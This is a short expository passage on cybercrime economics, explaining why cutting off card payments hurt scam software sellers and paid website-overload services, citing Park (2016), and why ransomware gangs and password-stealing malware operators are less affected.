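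Sellers tried money transfers, electronic cheques, PayPal and Bitcoin, but none of these replaced cards. By all accounts, the software sellers who tried PayPal and Bitcoin had little success. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that cutting off payments could also restrict services that overload websites for a fee. Cutting off payments works best against criminals who need many casual customers. Ransomware gangs, who encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key, can insist on cryptocurrency because the victim has a strong reason to work out how to pay. Criminals who use malware to steal passwords or company secrets don't need the victim to pay them.
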